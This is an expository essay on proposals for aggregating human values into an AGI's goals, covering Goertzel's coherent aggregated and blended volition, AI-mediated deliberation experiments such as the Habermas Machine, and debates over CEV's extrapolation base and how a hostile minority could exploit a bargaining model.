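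The difficulty comes more from the number of statements and the logical connections between them than from the number of people. If everyone gives a definite answer to every question and the AI adds up the distances without squaring them, it needs only the number of people who said yes to each question, so one list of totals could replace eight billion gobses. This shortcut fails with squared distances, because the AI then needs to know which answers came from the same person.

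Hardness results like these concern the worst cases, and software often does much better on ordinary ones. In *SAT Encodings for Distance-Based Belief Merging Operators* (2017), Konieczny, Lagniez and Marquis noted that very few implementations of merging existed and that one from 2008 could handle only about 20 variables (basic yes/no statements). They translated the problem into a form that general-purpose logic solvers could work on, and succeeded with hundreds of variables.

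The test used university timetables, for lack of examples from a real application. Each group of students had preferences, such as having all the lectures of a course in the same room, and each broken preference carried a penalty. Larger groups counted for more. The program also had to respect fixed rules, for instance that a teacher can't give two lectures at once. The task resembles CAV in that the program combined people's goals subject to consistency. When it minimized the sum of the distances, it solved all 150 problems within 212 seconds each. Rules that depend on how dissatisfaction is distributed took longer. With 15 groups and a limit of 15 minutes, a rule that gives priority to the most dissatisfied group solved only 18 of 25 problems when distance was a weighted count of differences. In this test, a fairer compromise was harder to compute than the one with the smallest total distance.

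*SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) tested similar methods on artificial data and real preferences, and found that they scaled well beyond recent alternatives. According to the Guide to Experiments in COMSOC, one experiment used 1,000 simulated voters and up to 100 candidates. Ranking 100 candidates means settling 4,950 comparisons between pairs, all consistent with one another. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by the same researchers, still describes the general problem as "notoriously hard" and presents practical methods for finding exact answers under several rules.

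On this evidence, Goertzel was right that someone could build a small version of CAV. With the tools of 2010, it might have covered a couple of dozen statements. Today a researcher could start with the *bm2cnf compiler*, the program for the timetabling work, which the French laboratory CRIL describes on its website, but would have to add measures of evidence and compactness. If compactness means the length of the shortest computer program that produces a gobs, no algorithm can calculate it for every gobs, so the researcher would need a cruder measure, such as the number of symbols in a list of statements.

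Doing the same for humanity would be much harder. A timetable has clear rules and a few kinds of preference, but nobody knows how to write down everything a person wants and believes as a list of logical statements, and better solvers would not help with that. An approximate answer might not be good enough either, since the tied views in the court case have equal scores but lead to opposite verdicts. Goertzel's claim that CAV would be easier to compute than CEV still seems right, because CEV needs a model of what people want now and must then work out how they would change.

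### Getting the goals and beliefs

Goertzel expected to get people's gobses from their brains. He thought some variant of CAV might be possible once scientists understood the brain well and could scan it without surgery. He thought this might happen within a few decades if forecasts like futurist Ray Kurzweil's were right.

Tim Tyler, a commenter on the post, asked what would happen if people built intelligent machines long before such scans were possible. Goertzel replied that an AGI whose general aim was to please people might develop the scanning technology itself and then use it to carry out CAV. Tyler answered that this assumed a solution to the problem they were trying to solve. If the first AGI is safe, it can help to improve its successors, but the difficulty is getting the first one right.

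Tyler's objection seems correct. In Goertzel's scenario, the AGI has to care about people, understand roughly what they want and be willing to replace its own goals before anyone has used CAV. CAV might then make a benevolent AGI fairer or more precise, but it would not make the AGI benevolent in the first place. How to do that is much the same value-loading problem that Bostrom left open for CEV.

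Asking people what they want and believe would avoid the wait for brain scans, but people often don't know, and they would have a reason to lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a merging rule counts differences, people can generally get a result closer to their real views by misreporting them. In the example with squared distances, the three people who wanted no to everything were in the majority but lost on one question. With a superintelligence at stake, many people would be tempted to exaggerate.

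Goertzel did not claim that CAV would make an AGI safe by itself. After another commenter, Terren, said that CAV was almost certainly not provably friendly, Goertzel edited the post to acknowledge that it was not. He added that it was unclear whether CEV would be either, even if someone could fully formalise it, though he thought it might be possible to prove theorems about the benefits and limits of CAV. He also distinguished the content of an AGI's goals, which CAV is meant to provide, from two other problems: getting the AGI to pursue its goals rationally, and preserving the spirit of those goals while it rewrites its own code. He was optimistic that his OpenCog design could solve the first problem, which left the second as the main open question.

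Goertzel was still working on stability fourteen years later. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he considers how an AGI could improve itself in ways its earlier versions would not have foreseen and still preserve certain essential features. He now treats controlled change in an AGI's goals as a possible alternative to keeping them fixed. That suits CAV, which is supposed to change as people do, but makes it harder to say when an AGI's goals have changed too much.

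## What does coherent blended volition change, and has anything like it been tried?

Under coherent blended volition (CBV), people would work out a shared set of values by talking to one another, whereas under CEV a program would work it out for them. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) introduced the name in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* because readers of Goertzel's earlier proposal had taken "aggregated" to mean "averaged". Goertzel had wanted something more like a good synthesis.

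Goertzel and Pitt did not think anyone could guarantee that an AGI would be good for people. They listed nine ways to improve the odds, and CBV comes under the sixth, which is to encourage long, serious discussion between people who disagree.

### Blends and averages

The idea of a blend in coherent blended volition comes from Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, whose book *The Way We Think* (2002) describes how people form new concepts by combining parts of old ones. A houseboat, for example, combines a home and a boat, but also has a feature that houses and most boats lack, since its neighbours may move their homes elsewhere. A good blend keeps what is essential to each source, leaves out a lot, and makes something new from what remains.

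Suppose no ferry runs to an island on Sundays. Half the islanders want an ordinary twelve-hour service, with the shops open to match. The other half keep the Sabbath and want no service. The average of their answers is six hours. A six-hour service might please hardly anyone, because the Sabbath-keepers would still have lorries and shopping on a Sunday, and the others would get only half the service they wanted.

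Now suppose the islanders talk. The people who want a ferry care mostly about seeing relatives who have moved to the mainland. The churchgoers care mostly that the day is quiet and that nobody has to work. They might agree on a free boat for visitors, crewed by volunteers from outside the church, which runs for six hours after the morning service and carries no freight. The shops would stay shut. On a scale that counts only hours, this plan is identical to the average. The scale leaves out details such as who crews the boat and what it carries, and somebody has to notice these before any calculation can include them.

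An AI running CAV could find the same plan if it had a full enough record of what each islander cared about. In CBV, the islanders find the plan themselves and judge whether it is good enough.

Goertzel and Pitt give two standards for how widely a blend must be accepted. In one passage, everybody must agree that the blend captures enough of the essence of their own view. In another, the parties need only agree "to some extent". LessWrong's summary uses the strict version, describing a solution "with which no human would disagree". If each person independently has a 99% chance of accepting a blend, the chance that 100 people all accept it is about 37%, and for 1,000 people it is about 0.004%, so the strict version is unworkable for humanity. The looser version could work, but Goertzel and Pitt don't say how much agreement is enough, or whether a "party" is a person or a group with a representative.

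Their own example is a man much like Fred, Bob Jones, who often longs to kill all Martians but deeply wants to be nonviolent. They don't say what CBV would do about him, but presumably someone would have to ask Bob why he wants to kill Martians and whether a good planetary defence would satisfy him instead.

### Giving the work to people

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to define their shared values together, extrapolating and reconciling their own wishes with help from the internet, rather than leave the task to a machine. They expected a deep enough discussion to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV, since people who explore the consequences of their views together may learn things and change their minds.

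Goertzel and Pitt did not think the internet of 2012 was suitable. People mostly talked to others who shared their interests, in messages of 140 characters, and search engines showed them what they already liked. As an extreme example, they mention people who went to YouTube pages for rock videos to announce that classical music or jazz was better. Goertzel and Pitt wanted people who would not normally meet to have long exchanges about difficult subjects, including their feelings.

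Goertzel and Pitt's main model for coherent blended volition was a method from Adam Kahane's book *Solving Tough Problems* (2004), which South Africans used while they were trying to end apartheid peacefully. People from opposing sides explore possible futures together in great detail. According to Goertzel and Pitt, this builds emotional bonds, gets people away from unhelpful abstractions, and produces ideas that nobody with a single point of view would have had. The South African case is an encouraging precedent because the two sides disagreed so deeply. But many other things helped to end apartheid, so it is hard to know how much the method contributed. People may also find it easier to agree on what could happen than on what should happen.

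Goertzel and Pitt also considered the Delphi method, in which anonymous experts submit forecasts or policy recommendations, a facilitator summarises them, and the experts respond to the summary in the next round. They suggested that the facilitator could be an AGI, which could handle far more experts than a human could and deliberately choose ones who disagreed. Anonymity may make people more honest, but it removes the personal bonds that Kahane's method depends on.

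They pointed to New Zealand as an example of how to gather many people's views. In 2007 the police there invited the public to help draft a new Policing Act on a wiki that anyone could edit, before a draft went to parliament. A wiki does not show who has accepted the result, however. An editor may leave a sentence alone because they agree with it, never read it, or have given up.

### Is this easier than CEV?

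Goertzel and Pitt claimed that the internet tools for CBV, though difficult to create, would be significantly easier to create than software that could perform CEV. That seems right, because people already know how to hold a structured discussion, but nobody knows how to write a program that extrapolates a person. A small group could start work on a blend now.

A blend for all of humanity is much harder. Suppose people meet in groups of five, and each group writes a statement and sends one member to a new group of five, which blends the five statements, and so on. Fifteen levels would be enough for eight billion people, but someone who approved the first statement might find nothing of theirs in the fifteenth. Everyone would then have to read the final blend and decide whether they could accept it, and if enough people couldn't, the groups would have to start again.

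Coherent blended volition also has a timing problem, much like the one Tim Tyler raised about CAV. An AGI can't act as the facilitator unless somebody has already built one with acceptable goals. A weaker AI could do the job, as later experiments show, but people would still have to finish the blend before anyone launched a powerful AGI. Goertzel and Pitt therefore wanted the discussion tools and AGI to develop together, and they considered an "AGI Nanny" that would hold back dangerous technology in the meantime.

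Like CAV, CBV leaves the value-loading problem unsolved, since even a finished blend would only be a text people had agreed to.

### The islander who says no

If an islander believes that any Sunday boat is a sin, no plan that includes one keeps the essence of his view. Giving him a veto would prevent 600 people from visiting their families, but denying him a veto would let the other islanders impose the plan on him. A veto would also reward stubbornness, because someone who calls every plan intolerable may get more concessions than someone who admits they could live with one.

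Goertzel and Pitt accept that people sometimes have to agree to disagree. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) similarly argues that people need not agree about everything for an AI to be given goals compatible with human values, and that many people with different preferences live together without conflict. But it adds that consensus may be impossible without adequate resources. A rich island could build a second harbour where the objector would never see or hear the boat, which would help if he objected to the noise but not if he thought the boat was sinful.

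The blend also depends on who asks the questions. People are likely to answer "How many hours should the ferry run?" with a number and "What is Sunday for?" by explaining what they care about. The ferry company and the minister would probably ask different questions and get different blends. Someone also has to choose the participants and decide when to stop. These choices matter as much as Goertzel's free parameters did in CAV, and they are harder to spot because nobody has to write them down in a formula.

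The most important thing lost in moving from CEV to CBV may be the moral growth that CEV was meant to capture. Suppose both halves of the island take it for granted that the migrant workers on the fish farm should have no say. The workers don't take part, so the blend leaves them out, and everyone who did take part is satisfied. An AI running CEV might find that both groups would be ashamed of this if they knew the workers better, but under CBV someone has to raise the issue.

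Discussion can also produce moral growth, and people who change their own minds can usually explain why. They would find it harder to explain a view that an AI said they would eventually have reached. So how much CBV loses by not extrapolating depends partly on how far people's views move when they deliberate, which researchers have measured.

### The Habermas Machine

The most relevant experiments tested several things Goertzel and Pitt had hoped for, though none was based on CBV. Their designers drew on other work and wanted to improve democratic deliberation or the behaviour of chatbots.

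Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named the mediator the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

Participants usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spent five minutes privately writing an opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The participants ranked those statements and wrote private criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new versions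 for them to rank. Each question took about 15 minutes. This is close to the Delphi method with an AI as facilitator, although the participants were ordinary members of the public rather than experts.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the mediator, with a generous bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the human mediators' by 56% to 44%. The human mediators wrote shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. The machine's advantage was modest, and because the human mediators were amateurs, the result doesn't show how it would do against someone like Kahane.

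Criticism improved the statements. Participants in three sets of groups preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran a further experiment in which 245 people all wrote criticisms but only one version of the machine received them. Groups ranked that version's statements higher. The islanders' objections could therefore be useful even if the islanders had no veto.

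The discussions also left people less divided. The researchers scored each group by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 would score 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In the first set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. There was no such change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, which suggests the shared statement made a difference.

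Tessler and colleagues also asked participants, after each question, which text best expressed their current view. Participants chose the group's final statement over the opinion they had written in two thirds of cases. That is close to the consent that Goertzel and Pitt wanted, but in the other third, people preferred their own words. Participants could also endorse a statement because it described a disagreement fairly, and a fair description of the ferry dispute would not settle whether to run a ferry.

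Minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which matched the minority's average share of a divided group, and 36% after the criticisms. This should reassure anyone who expects an AI mediator to side with the majority, but the added weight could also teach people to exaggerate their criticisms. Opinions that changed still tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

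The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. All the groups discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion across the assembly moved in a consistent direction, though the evidence was weaker for the last three in this table.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
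| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Opinions about Brexit did not change. The researchers looked for signs that slanted statements from the AI had caused the shifts and found none.

These shifts show that three hours of structured deliberation can change people's minds, even about asylum, but they may not amount to moral growth. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding, and the machine could not check facts, so a misinformed group could get a misinformed statement. In CEV's terms, the participants had grown up a little farther together, but there was little reason to think they knew more, except about one another. Someone who wanted stricter asylum rules might attribute the change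 to politeness. The researchers had also vetted their questions to avoid provoking offensive comments, so the experiment probably missed some of the most bitter disputes.

Better conversation doesn't always bring people's views together. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant that suggested ways to rephrase messages in divisive political conversations. When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on policy. This result supports Goertzel and Pitt's hope that careful moderation would help opposing groups understand each other, but groups that understand each other may still not agree on a plan.

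### Writing rules for a chatbot

Nobody used the Habermas Machine's statements to set an AI's goals. The AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried something closer to that in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), they asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative of US adults by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform that sorts people into groups with similar opinions and finds points they agree on. They could vote on existing rules or add their own.

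In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues turned principles gathered from the public into a "constitution", a list of principles in plain language, and trained a language model to follow it. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a baseline model and did equally well on ordinary tasks. So a company can train a working chatbot on principles from the public without making it less capable.

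This was closer to aggregation than to blending, because people voted on rules one at a time and nobody had to accept the whole list. Most people might vote for a chatbot to be honest, and most might vote for it to be kind, without anyone deciding what it should say to someone who shows it a bad poem. In a blend, people would have to discuss cases like this. Less bias is a good result, but it does not show whether the participants would recognise the chatbot as the one they had asked for.

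OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the programme, drawing on interviews with some of the teams and on their own experience of running participation exercises. They found several assumptions that the teams shared but mostly left unstated, and they encouraged other kinds of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. This is the framing problem on a larger scale, because comparing the results of teams that start from the same assumptions will not reveal what those assumptions left out.

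*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes collecting people's values rather than their votes or opinions. It treats values as "attentional policies", roughly the things a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them, and sets out criteria for gathering these and combining them into a target for AI. On the island, someone would ask people what they notice on a good Sunday. They might mention the quiet or their grandchildren before anyone mentioned hours, and those answers would be a good start on a blend.

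### What researchers have argued about since

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) examines the Habermas Machine using a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. Fishkin argued that it is hard to include everyone, count them equally and have them deliberate seriously all at once. Elections achieve the first two and citizens' assemblies the last two. An AI that could read thousands of opinions might make it easier to do all three.

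But the same essay describes a new way the Habermas Machine could treat people unequally. It has to predict how each person would vote in its simulated election, and it may do this badly for people who write in non-standard English, so that their votes are counted for the wrong statements. Someone also has to choose how to combine the votes. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, researchers working on an earlier version tried rules that ranged from weighing everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Choosing among these rules is much like choosing between averages in CAV, although participants in the Habermas Machine see the result and can object to it.

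Some critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because Habermas did not think people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. The paper concludes from this and other critiques that endorsement is not enough, and that people must be able to trace and contest what happened to their contributions. CBV needs this too, because people can hardly agree that a blend contains enough of their view if they can't find their view in it.

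*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic discussion. Participants in the main Habermas Machine experiments wrote to a machine and never spoke to one another, so they had little chance to form the bonds that Kahane's method relies on. The results suggest that people can find common ground without such bonds. It is unclear whether they would keep to an agreement with strangers when it required sacrifices, as South Africans had to do.

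*Habermolt* (2026) identifies a different limit, the scarcity of human attention. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Goertzel and Pitt made a similar suggestion in 2012, that an AGI could make routine political decisions from "shadows" of people's beliefs and consult the people themselves on contentious issues.

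AI representatives might make a blend for eight billion people practical, but a program would again do much of the work that CBV gives to people. A representative has to predict how you would respond to an argument you have never heard, which is a short extrapolation. The longer the representatives talk without consulting anyone, the more the process resembles CEV. People could limit this by checking the results often, but that would take up attention that the representatives were supposed to save.

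### What Goertzel has said since 2020

Goertzel does not seem to have developed CBV further, but he has become friendlier towards CEV. In his 2024 paper on metagoals, he wrote that AGIs would come fairly close to CEV if they collaborated closely with diverse communities of people while moving towards a reflective equilibrium, in which their values and judgments fit together. People take part throughout this version of CEV, so it sounds a lot like CBV. He added that CEV is not very precisely defined and therefore offers motivation more than guidance.

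Goertzel also thinks, in the same paper, that human goals are so ambiguous and changeable that an exact copy of any particular set of them, placed in an AGI, would probably not be coherent. If so, no blend would be final, because people would have to keep renewing it and the AGI would have to keep accepting the new versions.

In October 2025 Goertzel published *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reply mentions neither CEV nor CBV. He argues that an AGI is much less likely to have narrow, destructive goals if thousands or millions of different people help develop and govern it. He still wants wide participation, but in building and running the AGI rather than in agreeing on its values beforehand.

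Goertzel explained his current view in a 2026 debate with Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. As a boy in the 1970s, he found a book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, who predicted machines smarter than people and wanted the United Nations to put computers all over the world so that everyone could vote on what the new technology should be for. Goertzel's plan now leaves less to voters. He opposes fixing in place the "2026 values of some particular slice of human society", and would instead make compassion one of an AGI's main goals from the start and then raise the AGI much like a child. He says this approach has worked with his three adult children.

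This avoids the need for eight billion people to agree, but the designers have to choose the first goals. Compassion is a popular choice, though both sides on the island could claim it, one for the separated families and the other for the people who would have to work. Goertzel told Shapira that he had found a mathematical argument that a superintelligence that starts out compassionate, and has the right design, will probably stay compassionate as it rewrites itself. He had no such proof for an AGI of barely human intelligence, which is the kind people would have to raise.

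## Whose wishes count, and could a hostile few spoil the result?

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky wants an AGI to carry the values of only one part of society. But anyone who builds a CEV has to choose the people whose wishes the AI will extrapolate, known as the extrapolation base. The AI can't make this choice, because it has no wishes to consult until the base is chosen. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counted the base among CEV's free parameters. He asked, for example, whether it should include embryos, foetuses, and people with advanced dementia or in a vegetative state. Yudkowsky would include everyone alive and give them equal weight.

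### Why all living humans and no one else?

Some people would count the wishes of all mammals. On Arbital, Yudkowsky answers that if people ought to care about mammals, and would see this after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect mammals anyway and could give them a say. If they would not see it even then, adding mammals now might make a mistake permanent. He also warns that nobody knows what an extrapolated mammal would want, and that animals might outvote people and choose a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals.

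Yudkowsky sees that these arguments prove too much, because the programmers could also use them to exclude the rest of humanity. They could argue that if it is right to include everyone, their own extrapolated wishes will do so, and that if other people's wishes contain something horrible, they will be glad they left those wishes out.

He therefore relies on a political argument. Living people, unlike other mammals, might fund the project, allow it to go ahead, or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. He thinks "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without much negotiation because it is the obvious one. If Alice wants the AI to follow her wishes and not Bob's, she has to convince Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that her extrapolated wishes are closer to theirs than Bob's are. It would be simpler for them all to agree to extrapolate everybody.

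The dead are a harder case, because their wishes would probably be less alien than those of any other group Yudkowsky leaves out, and some of them contributed to the human project. But the physicist Leo Szilard, being dead, cannot complain, and extrapolated people can still include him if most of them think it would be fair. Yudkowsky says much the same about intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, some of whom may have wishes as strange to us as those of a parasitic wasp.

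The political argument does not explain everyone Yudkowsky includes in the base, however. Very young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people frozen in the hope of later revival) can't support or oppose the project either. He includes them partly because their relatives might take offence and because it keeps the boundary simple. He also thinks ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring powerless dead ones, and points out that the living will be present in the future the AI shapes. But a young chimpanzee is powerless too, and may live to see that future. To exclude it, he has to go back to the political argument, which would also exclude the tribes.

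### Is an equal share the obvious choice?

A commenter on the page, whose name is missing from the archived copy, did not think equal shares were an obvious point of agreement. Alice might want one share for each living person, and Bob one for every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their present influence. Dennis would count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter thought people could reasonably argue for any of these.

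The commenter also used Yudkowsky's political argument against him. If the aim is to stop people fighting over the AI, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal shares would take away most of the influence that researchers, investors and regulators have now. If 1,000 people built the AI, equal shares among eight billion people would give them one eight-millionth of the influence between them. Even a 1% chance of keeping control for themselves would give them 80,000 times as much expected influence.

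Yudkowsky doubted that his answer would satisfy the commenter, but he added passages to the page on selfish majorities and on why CEV should include everyone. They explain why equal shares would be decent and give the project's contributors a limited veto, but they do not show that powerful people would accept equal shares. In the comments on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a 2023 post by Thomas Cederborg, someone similarly argued that a country with a strong army will accept a deal only if it looks better than acting without one. Equal shares may be the easiest rule to defend in public, but the people most able to break the agreement would also gain the most from breaking it.

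### Animals and digital minds

Moret (2023), in *Taking into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which the AI would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being it could affect, including animals and future digital minds. He compares CEV with two narrower schemes. "CEO-CEV" would extrapolate only the wishes of the head of the company that built the AI, and "men-CEV" only those of men. Few of us would want to rely on the CEO coming, on reflection, to care about everyone else's interests as much as his own, and Moret argues that CEV makes animals rely on humans in the same way.

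He thinks their odds are worse than ours would be under a CEO. People tend to care most about those close and similar to them, and they already make farm animals suffer enormously for the pleasure of eating them. If men had treated women that way, men-CEV would look far more dangerous than it does.

Yudkowsky expects a small minority to be able to protect animals. Once a superintelligence can provide everything people need, hardly anyone will gain much from hurting animals, so the strong wishes of a few vegans should prevail. This is a reasonable answer to deliberate cruelty, but Moret worries more about harm that people would cause for other reasons or without noticing. People who love nature might fill other planets with wild animals whose lives contain more suffering than pleasure. An AI might create vast numbers of subprograms that can suffer, because suffering is useful for controlling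 behaviour, as it was in evolution. Digital minds are also easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they are in pain.

Moret has to explain how to count beings who don't exist yet. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted could cheat by creating huge numbers of minds that are very easy to please. He proposes that the AI instead act at each moment on the extrapolated wishes of those who exist then. Existing beings would decide which new beings to create, knowing that the newcomers would then have a say. If they created a planet of suffering animals, the animals' wishes would count as soon as they existed, and the AI would almost certainly end the suffering.

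This rule stops the AI from creating voters for its own convenience, but it does not stop the existing voters from doing so. A faction that won one decision could create a trillion digital minds that shared its views and then win every later decision. Moret expects extrapolated people to know better than to let worthless minds take over, but the faction would not consider its allies worthless.

The number of beings included is a problem even if nobody creates new minds. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. If insects outnumbered people a billion to one, and each counted for a millionth of a person because of doubts about its sentience, they would still outweigh humanity a thousand to one. That might be harmless if they all wanted only to avoid pain, but nobody knows what an extrapolated insect would want.

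It is also unclear what it would mean to extrapolate an animal's wishes. Moret argues that the AI could apply the same improvements to its model of a squirrel as to its model of a person, since neither can work out its own extrapolated wishes now. But Fred hopes to become a being who hates nobody, which gives the AI some evidence of how he would want to grow. A squirrel has no opinion about what to become, so the designers would have to choose the direction for it. Yudkowsky ran into the same problem with the six-month-old infant in 2004.

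Moret claims that there are very strong moral reasons for his version, but not that it would be best all things considered. Bostrom suggested the more cautious approach of starting with humans and including a mechanism for widening the base. This helps only if the mechanism can work without the consent of people who don't care about animals. A utilitarian critique titled *CEV* is more pessimistic about all these schemes, predicting that CEV will almost certainly never happen, because power politics, economics and natural selection shape the world more than moral philosophers do. If so, a version that mainly benefits beings who can't bargain is even less likely.

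### Grouping people by culture

Krzysztof Sołoducha, of the Military University of Technology in Poland, would count only humans' wishes but group them by culture. He proposes a "coherent, extrapolated and clustered volition" in *Analysis of the implications of the Moral Machine project* (2022). He wants people to trust self-driving cars, and he thinks they would distrust a machine if a committee had imposed its ethics.

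He takes his groups from the Moral Machine experiment, whose researchers sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. For example, people in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for saving the young. People in the Western cluster were less forgiving than those in the Southern cluster towards pedestrians who broke traffic rules. People in all three clusters preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

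Some of the preferences may reflect the experiment's format, which made people choose who should die. When Bigman and Gray let about 2,000 Americans and Britons choose equal treatment instead, almost all did so for choices such as that between a man and a woman. Sołoducha also asked 34 students whether a self-driving car abroad should follow its owner's preferences or those of local residents, and they split almost evenly. More of them wanted the rules to vary by country than by continent, province or city.

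Separate rules for three clusters could work for a self-driving car, which can change its rules at a border, but a superintelligence would have to make some decisions for everyone, such as whether to create new kinds of minds or settle other planets. Clustering also wouldn't protect a minority from the majority in its own cluster. Because the proposal uses the answers people give now, it would keep any prejudice that a whole culture shares.

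### If most people are selfish

Yudkowsky's "selfish bastards" problem is the possibility that a large majority would accept the abuse of others even after ideal reflection. In the example, 90% of people would choose a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being god-emperors so much that even strong objections from the other 10% would not outweigh their wishes. The people who paid for and built the AI are among the 10%.

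Christian Rovner had raised a similar worry in 2004, when the main protection Yudkowsky could offer was the Last Judge. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that the builders would have no good reason to give up control in this case. He says that doing so would be unfair to the artificial people, that the 90% never supported the project and so could not complain of betrayal, and that the builders would not regard the result as wiser than their own judgment, even after reflecting on it themselves.

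He suggests a check in three stages. The AI would first extrapolate what everyone wants. It would then extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed, and let them accept or reject the result without changing it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, but leave out any part of a person's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected this fallback too, the AI would shut down safely.

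The AI would also have to ignore certain thoughts. People might adjust their wishes to get past the check, so the AI would extrapolate them as if they did not care about being checked. Contributors might reject a tolerable result because they expected to prefer the fallback, so the AI would remove that motive and test only whether the result was too horrible to allow. With three possible outcomes, the contributors would have at most about 1.6 bits of influence, the same as the programmers had with three tries in the 2004 essay.

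Yudkowsky likes the fallback because anyone it excludes would have trouble objecting. If it is acceptable to act without regard for others, the builders may exclude people who would do so. But the fallback may not exclude the people in his own example, most of whom might care a great deal about other humans but not count artificial people among the "others" whose welfare matters. To exclude them, the designers would have to tell the AI that artificial people count, which is the kind of moral decision Yudkowsky hoped to leave to extrapolation.

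The check also brings back some of the inequality the equal shares were meant to avoid. Someone who gave a billion dollars might have far more say over the veto than a junior programmer, and almost everyone on Earth would have none. That seems acceptable if the veto only stops horrors, but more worrying if the contributors were horrified by something harmless, as abolitionists in 1800 might have been by interracial marriage.

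### The parliament

The check deals with a cruel majority, but a cruel minority could also be a problem, depending on how the AI resolves disagreements. Yudkowsky wanted a few people with strong wishes to be able to outweigh many people with weak ones, and Arbital illustrates this with Bostrom's parliamentary model.

Bostrom designed the model in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. For example, someone who gives a 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on everything else to get this.

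If a simple majority won every vote, the egoists could ignore the utilitarians. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the parliament picks a vote at random, so that an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins. The false belief gives delegates a reason to bargain with even small parties, without the decision actually being random. *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) developed the idea more formally and favoured a version with proportional chances.

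In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories. They would negotiate on the assumption that if the talks failed, a person chosen at random would become dictator. What each person could expect from that outcome is called the random-dictator baseline, and no delegate would accept a deal worse than that.

### What a hostile 1% could demand

Cederborg showed in 2023 that this baseline rewards people who want to hurt others. One commenter suggested a small example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose that for each of the four ordinary people, sharing the cake is worth 1 and a spanking is worth −10. If they believe that one of the five votes will decide the matter at random, they can expect

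0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2.

They would be better off giving the sadist the whole cake, an outcome worth 0 to them. They would even agree to a mild spanking, worth −1, if the sadist demanded it. Yet without bargaining, cake would have won by four votes to one.

In Cederborg's version, a tiny number of religious fanatics want the AI to punish everyone else as heretics. He assumes that the AI extrapolates everyone perfectly and that each delegate represents their person faithfully. The fanatics sincerely want the heretics to suffer as much as possible, but would prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one. The heretics' delegates believe the maximum punishment could win, so they vote for the lesser one.

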